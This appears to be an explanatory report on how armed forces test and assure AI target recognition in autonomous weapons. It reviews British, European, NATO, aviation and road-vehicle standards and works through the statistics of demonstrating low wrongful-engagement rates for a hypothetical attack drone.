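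The level of approval a project needs depends on its ethical risk rating. Projects rated critical or severe go to the ministry's second most senior official or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Those rated major go to defence-wide oversight, such as a joint committee, and lower-rated ones stay within the organisation running the project. Weapons are supposed to get special attention, but whether a weapon reaches the central AI policy unit still depends on its rating. The ministry rates residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. If the drone's developers rely on a map boundary and a smoke sensor to protect civilians, assessors could lower the drone's rating, and with it the level of approval, before anyone has tested either safeguard.

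The ministry gives more useful guidance on how to specify a learned model. Engineers normally trace each requirement down to the code that satisfies it. The ministry acknowledges that this is often impossible in machine learning, since no line of code corresponds to "recognise armoured vehicles". A project must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. The requirement must also describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data. For the drone, "95% recall" would become a requirement that a tester can check, such as 95% recall on vehicles seen from 100 to 400 metres, in stated seasons and densities of smoke, on roads where one vehicle in a hundred is armoured.

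### British rules on data and retesting

JSP 936 requires separate training, test and verification data, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the finished model. It also recommends, but does not require, collecting the verification data separately where possible. Separate collection would prevent neighbouring video frames from ending up in different sets, which the US ban on shared examples allows.

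Two other recommendations can mislead a team that follows both. The ministry advises balancing data, which may mean including more examples of rare classes than occur in reality. It also advises that when a team splits one dataset into three, each part should have the same characteristics as the whole. A team might collect equal numbers of armoured and civilian vehicles to help training, then split the collection so that the verification set is also half armoured. The drone would then score the 98% precision that fell to 33% over the supply road. The ministry also advises taking real-world distributions into account, so the safest reading is to balance the training data and verify the model on realistic proportions.

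The ministry also warns that AI can rely on different features of synthetic data than a person would. A simulated tank that looks convincing to an officer may have unusually smooth edges, and a network can learn to identify tanks by those edges.

Testing must cover the whole operating envelope, which the ministry calls the operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. The project must also show that the system behaves safely outside the envelope, and must limit what the system does, for instance by place, time or function. Limits on place are easy to enforce, but detecting that the drone has encountered a kind of tractor absent from its training pictures is much harder, because the network may give the tractor a high score without indicating any uncertainty.

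After a model is retrained, testers must check both the new behaviour and the old. Once the system is in service, staff must keep checking how well it performs and whether its surroundings still match the conditions it was approved for. A drone that has lost its data link would have to make these checks itself.

The British position on explanation is more permissive than the American one. The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain a neural network's individual decisions in human terms, and argues that a system should be judged by its performance and overall risk. A project can therefore use a vision network without being able to explain why it labelled a tractor as a tank, but must then rely almost entirely on test evidence to justify using it. The ministry also states that a project must not adopt AI if the remaining uncertainty is too great.

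Testers need access to the model and its data to produce such evidence. The British rules recommend that contracts consider access to data and algorithms, which is a weaker provision than the US manual's. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says that standard defence contracts do not secure the data rights and through-life assurance that AI needs. In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

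### European work on a changing battlefield

The European Defence Agency supports military cooperation among EU countries. Its working group of officials, researchers and employees of arms makers such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA offered *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) as "food for thought". The paper is not binding, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses.

The group's most important argument is that a weapon's operating conditions change faster than a civil aircraft's, because an enemy is trying to change them. Civil aircraft operate in conditions that change slowly and that regulators define closely. In the group's example, a fighter aircraft carries a model that detects anti-aircraft missile batteries. The enemy covers the batteries with vegetation overnight, and the model begins to miss them. The air force needs to retrain the model before the next morning's mission, which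 leaves no time to repeat the full development and approval process.

The agency concludes that "new approaches need to be invented", and that the authorities who approve weapons should help to formalise a trade-off between safety and mission aims. It proposes incremental qualification, in which each update passes defined stages of testing before it gradually enters live missions, but does not specify how much testing an overnight update needs. An air force could limit the new version to pointing out possible batteries to a pilot the next morning, and let it choose targets alone only after testers have repeated the older trials. JSP 936 would require those trials, because it calls for tests of existing behaviour after every update.

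The group is inconsistent about deception. It later describes tricks such as painting tanks pink as a remote concern, because autonomous vehicles still struggle with basic tasks like crossing open country without satellite navigation. That order of priorities makes sense for a robot that carries supplies. For a model that picks targets, the earlier example of camouflaged batteries is a better guide, because an enemy can hide a vehicle cheaply and has good reason to.

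Because developers cannot test for every change in advance, the agency expects more reliance on runtime assurance, in which monitors check a system while it operates. A monitor might detect unusual images, switch to a backup, or reduce what the system is allowed to do. The agency lists several unsolved problems, including how to coordinate monitors across a swarm and how to run them without using up the power and memory the weapon needs.

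The agency also describes military data as scarce, incomplete and quickly out of date. It recommends synthetic data and models that need fewer examples, such as networks first trained for civil protection and then adapted. Both make a weapon easier to build but also require more testing. For example, a network first trained on flood rescues may have learned that people beside a vehicle need help, or it may have learned nothing useful about them.

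The European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025) divides development into ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, with a review at the end of each. Level 0 is an idea and needs no data. At level 1, researchers run small experiments on sample data and may write untidy code. Level 2 tests the principle on simulated or historical data, and level 3 produces a well-documented prototype. Later levels run from integration to monitoring in service. Military reviewers take part in the first reviews, so an officer could object to the drone's concept before anyone pays for a dataset.

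At level 3, the working group also offers a way to narrow down the endless possible test scenarios. Analysts list conditions that seem to make failures more likely, look for the reason each one does so, and group scenarios that share a cause. For the drone, dust, smoke and fog might all matter because they hide a vehicle's outline. Testers could then treat them as one group and vary how much of the outline is visible. This works only if the causal explanation is correct. Smoke that also blocks infrared, for example, would need its own tests.

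### A drone that finishes its own attack

The European Defence Agency's *Human Factors Case Study Annex* (2025) describes a fictional drone operator defending a position against armoured personnel carriers. Her drone can track a vehicle and complete the attack on its own if jamming cuts the link. She has used this function in the field only twice before.

She keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops. The drone cannot tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar vehicles and its processor is small. When she reaches the enemy carriers, they are moving fast and raising dust, which may confuse the drone. A colleague attacks manually and loses his connection on the final approach. She turns on the autonomous mode, confirms the target, and loses her video several hundred metres from it. A second drone overhead shows that the carrier has been hit.

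Nobody can abort an attack after the link fails. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses its link 400 metres from the target flies without an operator for 20 seconds. At 30 images a second, it processes 600 images in that time. The operator's confirmation applies to the vehicle she saw when the link failed. Dust could hide that vehicle for two seconds, and another vehicle could be in its place when the view clears.

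The working group asks whether the drone, after losing track of its target, looks for the same vehicle or chooses another. The answer also affects the weapon's legal category in the United States. A drone that attacks only the vehicle the operator confirmed is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and would be exempt from senior review. If it chooses a replacement, it is selecting its own target, so a tracking failure could change the weapon's category in flight. Testers should hide the target and record what the drone does next.

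The operator in the story has to decide within seconds whether to trust the drone's autonomous mode, and the working group suggests that the drone should estimate its own chance of tracking and hitting the target in the conditions she faces. For that estimate to be reliable, testers would need results for different distances, speeds and amounts of dust. The European Defence Agency gives no pass mark for any of these. Another of its annexes lists trustworthiness properties with suggested ways to measure them, such as recording errors and delays while the agency's testers simulate attacks.

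### NATO, AutoPractices and China

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance within well-defined use cases throughout a system's life. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard in November 2024 to turn the principles into something a project can follow. A shared standard would matter when one ally buys a weapon that another has tested. For now, British officials must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy.

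AutoPractices is a European research project on human agency, the part people play in decisions involving military AI. Its toolkit covers nine stages, from before development to review, reuse or retirement, and the fourth is testing, evaluation, verification and validation. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the team wrote the toolkit with people from different professions and published it in January 2026.

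The project's leader, Bode (2026), told a UN meeting that militaries should connect the people who use a system with those who worked on earlier stages, through continuing feedback and ways to contest decisions. This would fill a gap between testing and use. An operator who sees the drone mistake buses for tanks needs to be able to reach the testers and challenge the certificate. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, covers communication in the opposite direction, asking that test plans explain how results will reach those concerned. Finding time for operators to give feedback is difficult. In the European story, the operator's next drone is ready before she can think about the last attack. Automatic recording would help if someone examines the recordings.

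China has published diplomatic positions on autonomous weapons, including a 2022 working paper for the UN talks. The paper describes unacceptable weapons as having all five of these features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. It contains no test procedures. A drone whose developers freeze its network before launch would not learn during use, so it would fall outside the unacceptable category even if it often attacked the wrong vehicles.

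### Borrowing civil methods: AMLAS

British policy is to adopt civil standards where possible, after checking that they apply. When the Ministry of Defence buys a civil robot or autonomous vehicle containing AI, staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions its makers designed it for and those of military use. They must then test how much its performance drops. Civil methods for testing such systems may also work less well under military conditions.

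AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of an assurance case that deals with a learned component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. They designed it for supervised models that stop learning before use, like the drone's network. Defence teams already use some of the same ideas. The four data properties in JSP 936 (relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy) come from earlier work that two AMLAS developers helped write.

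The method has six stages, each producing evidence and a written argument about what the evidence shows.

1. Safety assurance scoping. The team describes the whole system, its surroundings and its hazards, and works out which safety requirements fall on the learned component. For the drone, one hazard is that a wrong label leads to a strike on a bus.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns each of those into requirements that a model can meet, covering performance and robustness. It then checks that they really would prevent the hazard.
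3. Data management. The team writes requirements for the data and collects three sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification. It records any gaps and justifies them.
4. Model learning. Developers train and compare models, and keep a log of their choices, including why they preferred one network to another.
5. Model verification. People with enough independence from the developers test the model on the verification data, and may use mathematical proof for some properties. If the model fails, the team returns to an earlier stage.
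6. Model deployment. Engineers install the model, test it within the whole system, and plan for its errors and for conditions that break the assumptions behind the earlier evidence.

The second stage shows how demanding a safety requirement can be. Suppose officials allow one civilian vehicle wrongly flagged in 1,000 flights, and each flight passes 50 civilian vehicles. The network may then wrongly flag only one vehicle in 50,000:

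allowed error rate = 1 ÷ (1,000 × 50) = 0.002%

The hypothetical network flagged 10 of 500 civilian vehicles, or 2%, in its held-out test. At that rate, it would flag about one civilian vehicle per flight, a thousand times the limit. The team must improve the network, add other safeguards such as a stricter strike rule, or restrict the drone to places without civilians.

The first stage is harder to apply to weapons. A civil safety team lists harmful events and tries to prevent them all. For the drone, an explosion is a hazard when it hits a bus and the purpose when it hits an enemy tank, so the team cannot define the hazard without making the same distinction as the network. A civil machine can often stop when it is unsure, but a drone that holds fire to spare a bus may leave soldiers facing a tank. The UK Ministry of Defence separates harmful effects from intended military effects, which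 allows a team to use the method, but someone must still decide how many missed tanks to accept to avoid one attack on a bus.

Data collection is the other weak point. A team testing a system that detects pedestrians can film thousands of crossings, and film more if it finds a gap, but the drone's team cannot film an enemy's new vehicle on demand in every kind of weather. AMLAS lets the team record this gap, and an assurance case that accounts for it might support using the drone only against older vehicles.

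It is also difficult to find objective criteria for accepting a finished assurance case, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people involved in certifying machinery. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict, but guidelines on structuring a case differ, and suppliers may want to hide parts of it to protect trade secrets. Judging a case also takes a high level of expertise in both safety and data science. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) report in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that UK defence lacks the knowledge, staff and infrastructure to assure AI at scale.

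### Aviation

Aircraft engineers traditionally draw the development process as a V. The left side goes down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to the design of each part, and the right side goes back up through tests of the parts and then of the whole aircraft. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expanded the V into a W for machine learning, and the European Defence Agency recommends the W-shaped process for military systems.

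In the first half of the W-shaped process, developers use ordinary computers to define the operating envelope, manage the data, and train and test the model. In the second half, they convert the model for the hardware it will run on and test it again there, so the process directly covers the compressed networks that small drones need. Testers treat the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs as a single item.

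The 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works with a person as a team, and level 3 decides and acts with advanced automation. The guidance covers only the first two levels. A drone that attacks after losing its link belongs in level 3, so a weapons team that applies the method to such a drone is using it outside its intended scope. EASA's consultation on its first formal proposal for AI ran from November 2025 into February 2026.

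SAE, a US engineering body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been jointly writing an aviation standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. It is meant to give aircraft makers a recognised way to show regulators that a machine-learning component is safe. The standard was still a draft in 2025, when the European Defence Agency used its idea of treating the model and its surrounding software as one item.

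Aviation regulators can rely on a stable environment more than armies can. Flight paths and procedures are known in advance, and everyone in the airspace is trying to avoid a collision. A long certification process is worthwhile if the operating envelope stays the same for ten years, but the camouflaged missile batteries changed the envelope in one night.

Civil aviation also uses accident investigations to improve safety. Airlines must report serious incidents, investigators recover the recorders, and manufacturers correct the whole fleet. An attack drone that explodes on impact usually destroys any recorder it carries. If it hits a bus behind enemy lines, the survivors can't report the error to the manufacturer, and the army that launched it may never learn of the mistake. Few reported errors are therefore weak evidence that a weapon makes few errors. Transmitting the drone's last images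 before impact would help, but jamming can prevent this and is most likely where the drone operates autonomously.

### Road vehicles and general AI risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for two sources of danger in cars. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The drone's confusion of tractors with tanks is the second kind of danger.

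ISO 21448 divides driving situations into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Engineers try to find the unknown unsafe situations and then change the vehicle so that it handles them safely. Road testing gradually reduces the number of unknown situations, because pedestrians and other drivers may be careless but rarely try to make a car fail. An enemy who discovers that a strip of cloth hides a tank from an autonomous weapon adds a situation to the unknown unsafe group, and will use it again for as long as it works.

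In December 2024 ISO extended this work to machine learning in ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can later turn into a full standard. Earlier that year ISO published a technical report, TR 5469, on AI in safety functions more generally. It sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards are enough on their own, are enough with additional measures, or cannot be met. A weapons team could use that classification when choosing a model, since it gives a reason to prefer a simpler model when one is adequate. The report sets no requirements, and ISO has been preparing a technical specification to follow it.

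In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which offers broader, voluntary guidance for any kind of AI. Its four functions are govern, which covers assigning responsibilities; map, which covers establishing the context and possible harms; measure, which covers analysing them; and manage, which covers deciding what to do. NIST deliberately leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation. A defence ministry could use the framework to notice that nobody is responsible for the risk of retraining, but a tester cannot use it to judge whether the drone is accurate enough.

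NIST also expects organisations to gather feedback from affected communities and give people a way to report problems. This works only if people can reach the developer and have some reason to. Civilians near a battlefield may have no telephone service and may fear punishment for contacting a foreign army, and telling them where the drone will fly would also warn the enemy. Humanitarian organisations might pass on some of what these civilians know, but too late to help with an overnight update.

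### What the documents cover

The table includes the US documents from the preceding section. "Numerical criteria" means a required level of performance. None of the documents sets a common limit on wrongful engagements.

| Document | Stages covered | Binding or advisory | Numerical criteria | Written for lethal autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Design to fielding, and review after major changes | Binding | None | Yes, along with other autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
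| US operational testing manual (2024) | Operational and live-fire testing, monitoring after fielding | Binding | None; each programme sets its own | No, military AI generally |
| US Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems (February 2025) | Early research to use in the field | Advisory | Left to each programme | No |
| US guidebook on autonomous systems (September 2025) | Mainly developmental testing | Advisory | Methods for setting them | No, military autonomy generally |
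| CaTE guidebook (April 2025) | Development and testing | Advisory | Left to each programme | Yes |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 (2024) | Planning to disposal | Binding, with some recommendations | None; each project sets its own | No, but weapons get special attention |
| European Defence Agency white paper and annexes (2025) | First idea to monitoring in service | Advisory | Suggested measures | No, but one case study concerns an armed drone |
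| NATO principles (2021) | Whole life cycle | Political commitment | None | No |
| AutoPractices toolkit (2026) | Before development to retirement | Advisory | Left to the user | No, military AI generally |
| AMLAS (2021) | Scoping to deployment of a learned component | Advisory | Left to the developer | No |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Design to use in service | Advisory | Failure rates from existing aviation rules | No |
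| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 (draft in 2025) | Development and approval | Advisory unless a regulator adopts it | Left to aviation regulators | No |
| ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Design to use on the road | Voluntary unless law or contract requires them | Left to the developer | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Development of safety functions | Advisory | None | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Whole life cycle | Voluntary | None | No |

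## How much a given amount of testing can prove

A programme that must choose its own limit on wrongful engagements must also show that its weapon stays within that limit. Suppose officials decide that the hypothetical drone may attack in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters with vehicles it should leave alone. They can easily calculate how many trials they need, provided the trials are independent of one another and resemble the drone's real use.

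### Counting trials without a failure

Treat each encounter as a trial and each wrongful attack as a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to rule out any rate that would make such a clean run unlikely, and they usually take "unlikely" to mean a chance below 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

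Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

95% upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%. After 3,000 such trials, they can claim a rate of at most about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999), which is more than four years of testing at 20 trials a day.

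The 95% means that a drone that fails exactly once in 10,000 encounters would pass the test by luck one time in twenty. It does not mean that a drone that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the drone was to meet the limit before the test.

A single failure raises the number of trials the drone needs to support the same claim from 29,956 to about 47,400, and a second raises it to about 63,000. These figures follow from a general formula in *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). Testers also have to decide in advance how many failures they will accept. If they plan for 29,956 clean trials and extend the test to 47,400 only after seeing one failure, a drone whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

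A drone that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate would complete 29,956 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a drone needs a failure rate far below the permitted one.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 0 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 29,956 |
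| Below 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about 47,400 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 in each of 12 conditions | 0 | 359,472 |

The last row applies when the officials want the limit to hold separately in each of twelve conditions, such as snow and smoke. Testers could instead divide 29,956 trials evenly among the twelve, but the roughly 2,500 trials in each condition could only show a rate below about 1 in 830. The drone could be attacking one bus in a thousand in snow while its average rate across all conditions looked acceptable.

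Even with 359,472 trials, a drone exactly at the limit in all twelve conditions would have a 46% chance of passing in at least one of them by luck. Keeping that chance to 5% takes about 55,000 clean trials per condition.

### When few of the vehicles are targets

A low failure rate per encounter can still mean that most attacks hit the wrong vehicle. Over the supply road described earlier, where one vehicle in a hundred was armoured, the drone's precision fell to 33%. Valid targets may be much rarer than that. If 1 object in 1,000 is a valid target, and a recogniser flags 95% of the valid targets it sees (its sensitivity, or recall) and 1% of everything else, only about 9% of the objects it flags will be valid targets.

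Among 100,000 objects there are 100 targets, and the recogniser flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right:

precision = 95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

On a test set of 500 targets and 500 other objects, the same recogniser flags 475 of the targets and 5 of the other objects. Its precision is 99% and its accuracy is 97%.

Engineers can work backwards from the share of alarms that must be right to the false-positive rate they need. If 1 object in 1,000 is a target and nine in ten alarms must be right, the recogniser may flag only about 1 in 9,500 non-targets. By the formula above, showing that it meets this limit takes about 28,400 non-targets without a single false alarm. A balanced test set of 1,000 objects contains only 500 non-targets. A recogniser that labelled all 500 correctly might still have a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and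 at that rate only about 14% of its alarms over the road would be right.

A test for wrongful attacks therefore needs far more civilian vehicles than tanks. They are also much easier to film.

### The classic results on very reliable systems

Software engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before neural networks became common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

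Fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward may not avoid the wait. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

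Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They analysed failures from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and each later fix removes a smaller part of the remaining risk.

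Kalra and Paddock applied the formula for trials without failures to cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that difference with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take 11 billion miles.

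The estimate of the time needed is dated because fleets have grown. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers on comparable roads. Measuring more frequent events takes much less driving. An independent study based on about 50 million miles found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

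However, Waymo gathered most of this evidence by driving on public roads, and an army cannot responsibly test an armed drone among the public. The army could fly unarmed drones over its own roads and record what they would have attacked. These flights would test the drones on many civilian vehicles, but not against an enemy trying to deceive them.

The classic results apply to extreme requirements, although they are sometimes read as proof that testing cannot establish safety at all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, "highly recommends" statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication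 that protects a crew from the enemy also makes faults more likely. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, which is expensive but possible. At that limit, the harder problem is making the trials independent, representative and relevant to the current version of the network.

### Trials that are not independent

A frozen network always gives the same picture the same label. Butler and Finelli explain that such software fails at random only because its inputs vary. The failure rate therefore depends on both the network and the scenes it is shown, and 29,956 trials carry full statistical weight only if each one uses a new scene drawn from the mix the drone will face.

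Real trials are rarely independent of one another. At thirty pictures a second, a drone's camera collects 30,000 pictures in under 17 minutes, but if they all show the same bus on the same road, they amount to little more than one trial.

Counting vehicles instead of pictures helps, but vehicles filmed on one flight share the light, the weather and the state of the lens. Statisticians have a rough correction for such clusters:

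effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Take 300 flights that each pass 100 vehicles, with a correlation of 0.1. The 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, so seeing no failures supports a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 900, not 1 in 10,000. The correction is only a guide, because testers who have seen no failures cannot directly measure how failures cluster. They have to assume a value for r or estimate it from something more frequent, such as near misses.

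Forty identical drones provide forty trials if each flies past a different bus, but only about one if they all fly past the same bus from the same angle. In use, correlated errors also make a mass failure more likely. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a given scene. If their errors were independent, forty drones sent to one village would almost never make more than one or two mistakes. If they share a network and see much the same scene, then about once in a thousand such missions all forty may attack the same wrong target. The average number of wrongful attacks is the same in both cases, so a limit on the average does not protect against a mass failure.

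Letting several different networks vote is an obvious remedy, but its calculated benefit depends entirely on the networks failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.

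Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even when the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, and one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard. For example, two networks might each mislabel 1% of buses. If their errors were independent, both would mislabel the same bus once in 10,000. Suppose instead that all the errors fall on the 2% of buses half hidden by smoke, and each network independently gets half of those wrong. Both then fail on 0.5% of buses, fifty times as often. Voting still helps, since 0.5% is better than 1%, but testers have to measure the joint failure rate directly instead of multiplying the separate ones.

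### Conditions that multiply

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of the 4,096 combinations described earlier (six conditions with four settings each) would take about 123 million trials without a failure. Adding a seventh condition with four settings would raise that to about 491 million. Testers therefore have to use results from one combination as evidence about others, which requires assumptions about how the conditions interact.

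Designed experiments vary several conditions at once. Suppose testers simplify the six conditions to two settings each and want 32 flights at every setting. If they change one condition at a time from a common baseline, they need 224 flights. If they fly each of the 64 combinations once, they get 32 flights at each setting of every condition, because each flight contributes to all six comparisons. This is an efficient way to detect an effect such as smoke cutting recall from 95% to 80%.

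The saving from designed experiments depends on the conditions having fairly regular effects. For example, smoke should do much the same harm in summer as in winter, or the analysis should include how smoke and season interact. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming such continuity in software, where failures come more from particular combinations of events than from too much of one stress. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that designed experiments can guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system's possible states, which they consider too numerous and irregular. The method is more useful for finding large, common effects than for ruling out rare failures.

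Combinatorial coverage rests on a weaker assumption, that most faults occur when only two or three conditions coincide. The six conditions have 240 possible pairs of settings and 1,280 possible triples. Each flight includes 15 of the pairs and 20 of the triples, so covering every triple takes at least 64 flights, far fewer than the 4,096 needed to cover every combination of all six. Testers can also measure exactly how much they have covered, such as 100% of pairs and 70% of triples.

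One test per triple is more informative for ordinary software than for a vision network. A program that reads "snow" and "light smoke" as menu settings will normally do the same thing each time it receives them. The drone's camera can produce countless different images in snow with light smoke, and one flight samples only a few of them. If the drone fails on one flight in ten under that combination, it would still pass a single test flight 90% of the time. Testers therefore need repeated flights under the same combination to estimate its failure rate.

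### Evidence after retraining

All these calculations assume that the drone and the way it is used stay the same. Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post on a system-safety mailing list, quotes Strigini, who defends the RAND argument on cars but says it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". That assumption fails if the drone's model is retrained or the enemy adopts new camouflage.

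Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a small repair to ordinary software can leave little of the earlier test evidence valid. A fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad that fault could be, though most models of software reliability assume that fixes work. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as good as the old one, engineers have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A cautious tester of a machine-learning model would therefore restart the count of trials without a failure at zero after each retraining.

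Recorded scenes remain more useful than flight results when the network changes. If the testing agency holds recordings of 30,000 independent encounters that the developers have never used, it can run each new network on them in hours and claim a new limit for the recogniser. The recordings cannot replace flights that test the whole drone, because if a new network labelled something differently early in a flight, the drone would take a different path and its camera would see things nobody recorded.

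Testers can also use unlabelled recordings by comparing the old network's decisions with the new one's. People need to examine only the decisions that changed, which may number a few hundred. The new failure rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the share of encounters in which the old network was right and the new one is wrong. Suppose earlier trials put the old rate below 1 in 10,000. If people examine every changed decision in 60,000 representative encounters and find none that got worse, that share is below about 1 in 20,000, and the new rate is below about 1.5 in 10,000. This combined limit is slightly less certain than either limit alone, because either could be wrong. The method does not help with camouflage that appeared after the recordings were made.

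Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence, because a team that retrains and retests after every failure is more likely to pass eventually by luck. If twelve successive networks were all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass would be 46%, even with fresh scenes for every test. Officials therefore need to know how many earlier versions failed.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run a million encounters in the time it takes to fly a few. Besides pure simulation, the Department of Defense recommends "live, virtual and constructive" testing, which mixes real equipment, people in simulators and wholly simulated forces. Simulation helps most with situations too dangerous or too rare to stage, such as a school bus driving through an artillery barrage.

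A million simulated encounters without a failure would put the simulated failure rate below about 3 in a million. The real rate could be much higher if the simulator leaves out whatever makes the drone fail. In general:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of encounters where the drone passes in the simulator but fails in reality

Testers can estimate the second term only by comparing simulated encounters with real ones. Suppose they stage 300 live encounters, reproduce each in the simulator, and find that the drone's pass or fail result matches every time. The second term could still be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, so the limit on the real failure rate is also about 1%. If the drone passed all 300 live encounters, those alone would give the same limit, and the million simulated runs would not have lowered it.

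To claim more, testers must assume that the simulator's errors are small or follow a pattern. They can support this assumption by validating parts of the simulator separately, which is cheaper than staging whole attacks. For instance, they might compare tens of thousands of real and simulated pictures of smoke and check that the network scores both similarly. This still assumes that a simulator with realistic parts also reproduces the rare combinations that lead to a wrongful strike.

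The simulator has to accurately reproduce whatever affects the drone's decisions. Sparrow and colleagues argue that simulation for autonomous systems must explore the limits of their decision-making, whereas engineers are used to exploring physical limits such as speed and range. A flight simulator may reproduce the drone's turning circle to within a metre but draw tractors that are too easy to tell from tanks.

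Simulated failures are still useful because testers can recreate each scene in a live trial. If the drone fails there too, the fault is real, even if the simulator is crude.

### Counting earlier evidence

Testers always know something about a new drone before trials begin. Its developers may have built similar ones, and its predecessor may have flown thousands of times. Bayesian statistics lets testers take this knowledge into account. They state how probable they think each possible failure rate is before the trials, then use the results to revise those probabilities.

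Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a clean run. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. An even chance of running a billion hours without failing requires a billion failure-free hours first.

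Prior belief can count as a number of failure-free hours or trials that the system has already completed. Suppose experts agree that experience with a drone's predecessor is worth 20,000 failure-free encounters with the new one. The army then needs only 10,000 new encounters without a failure, instead of 30,000, to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

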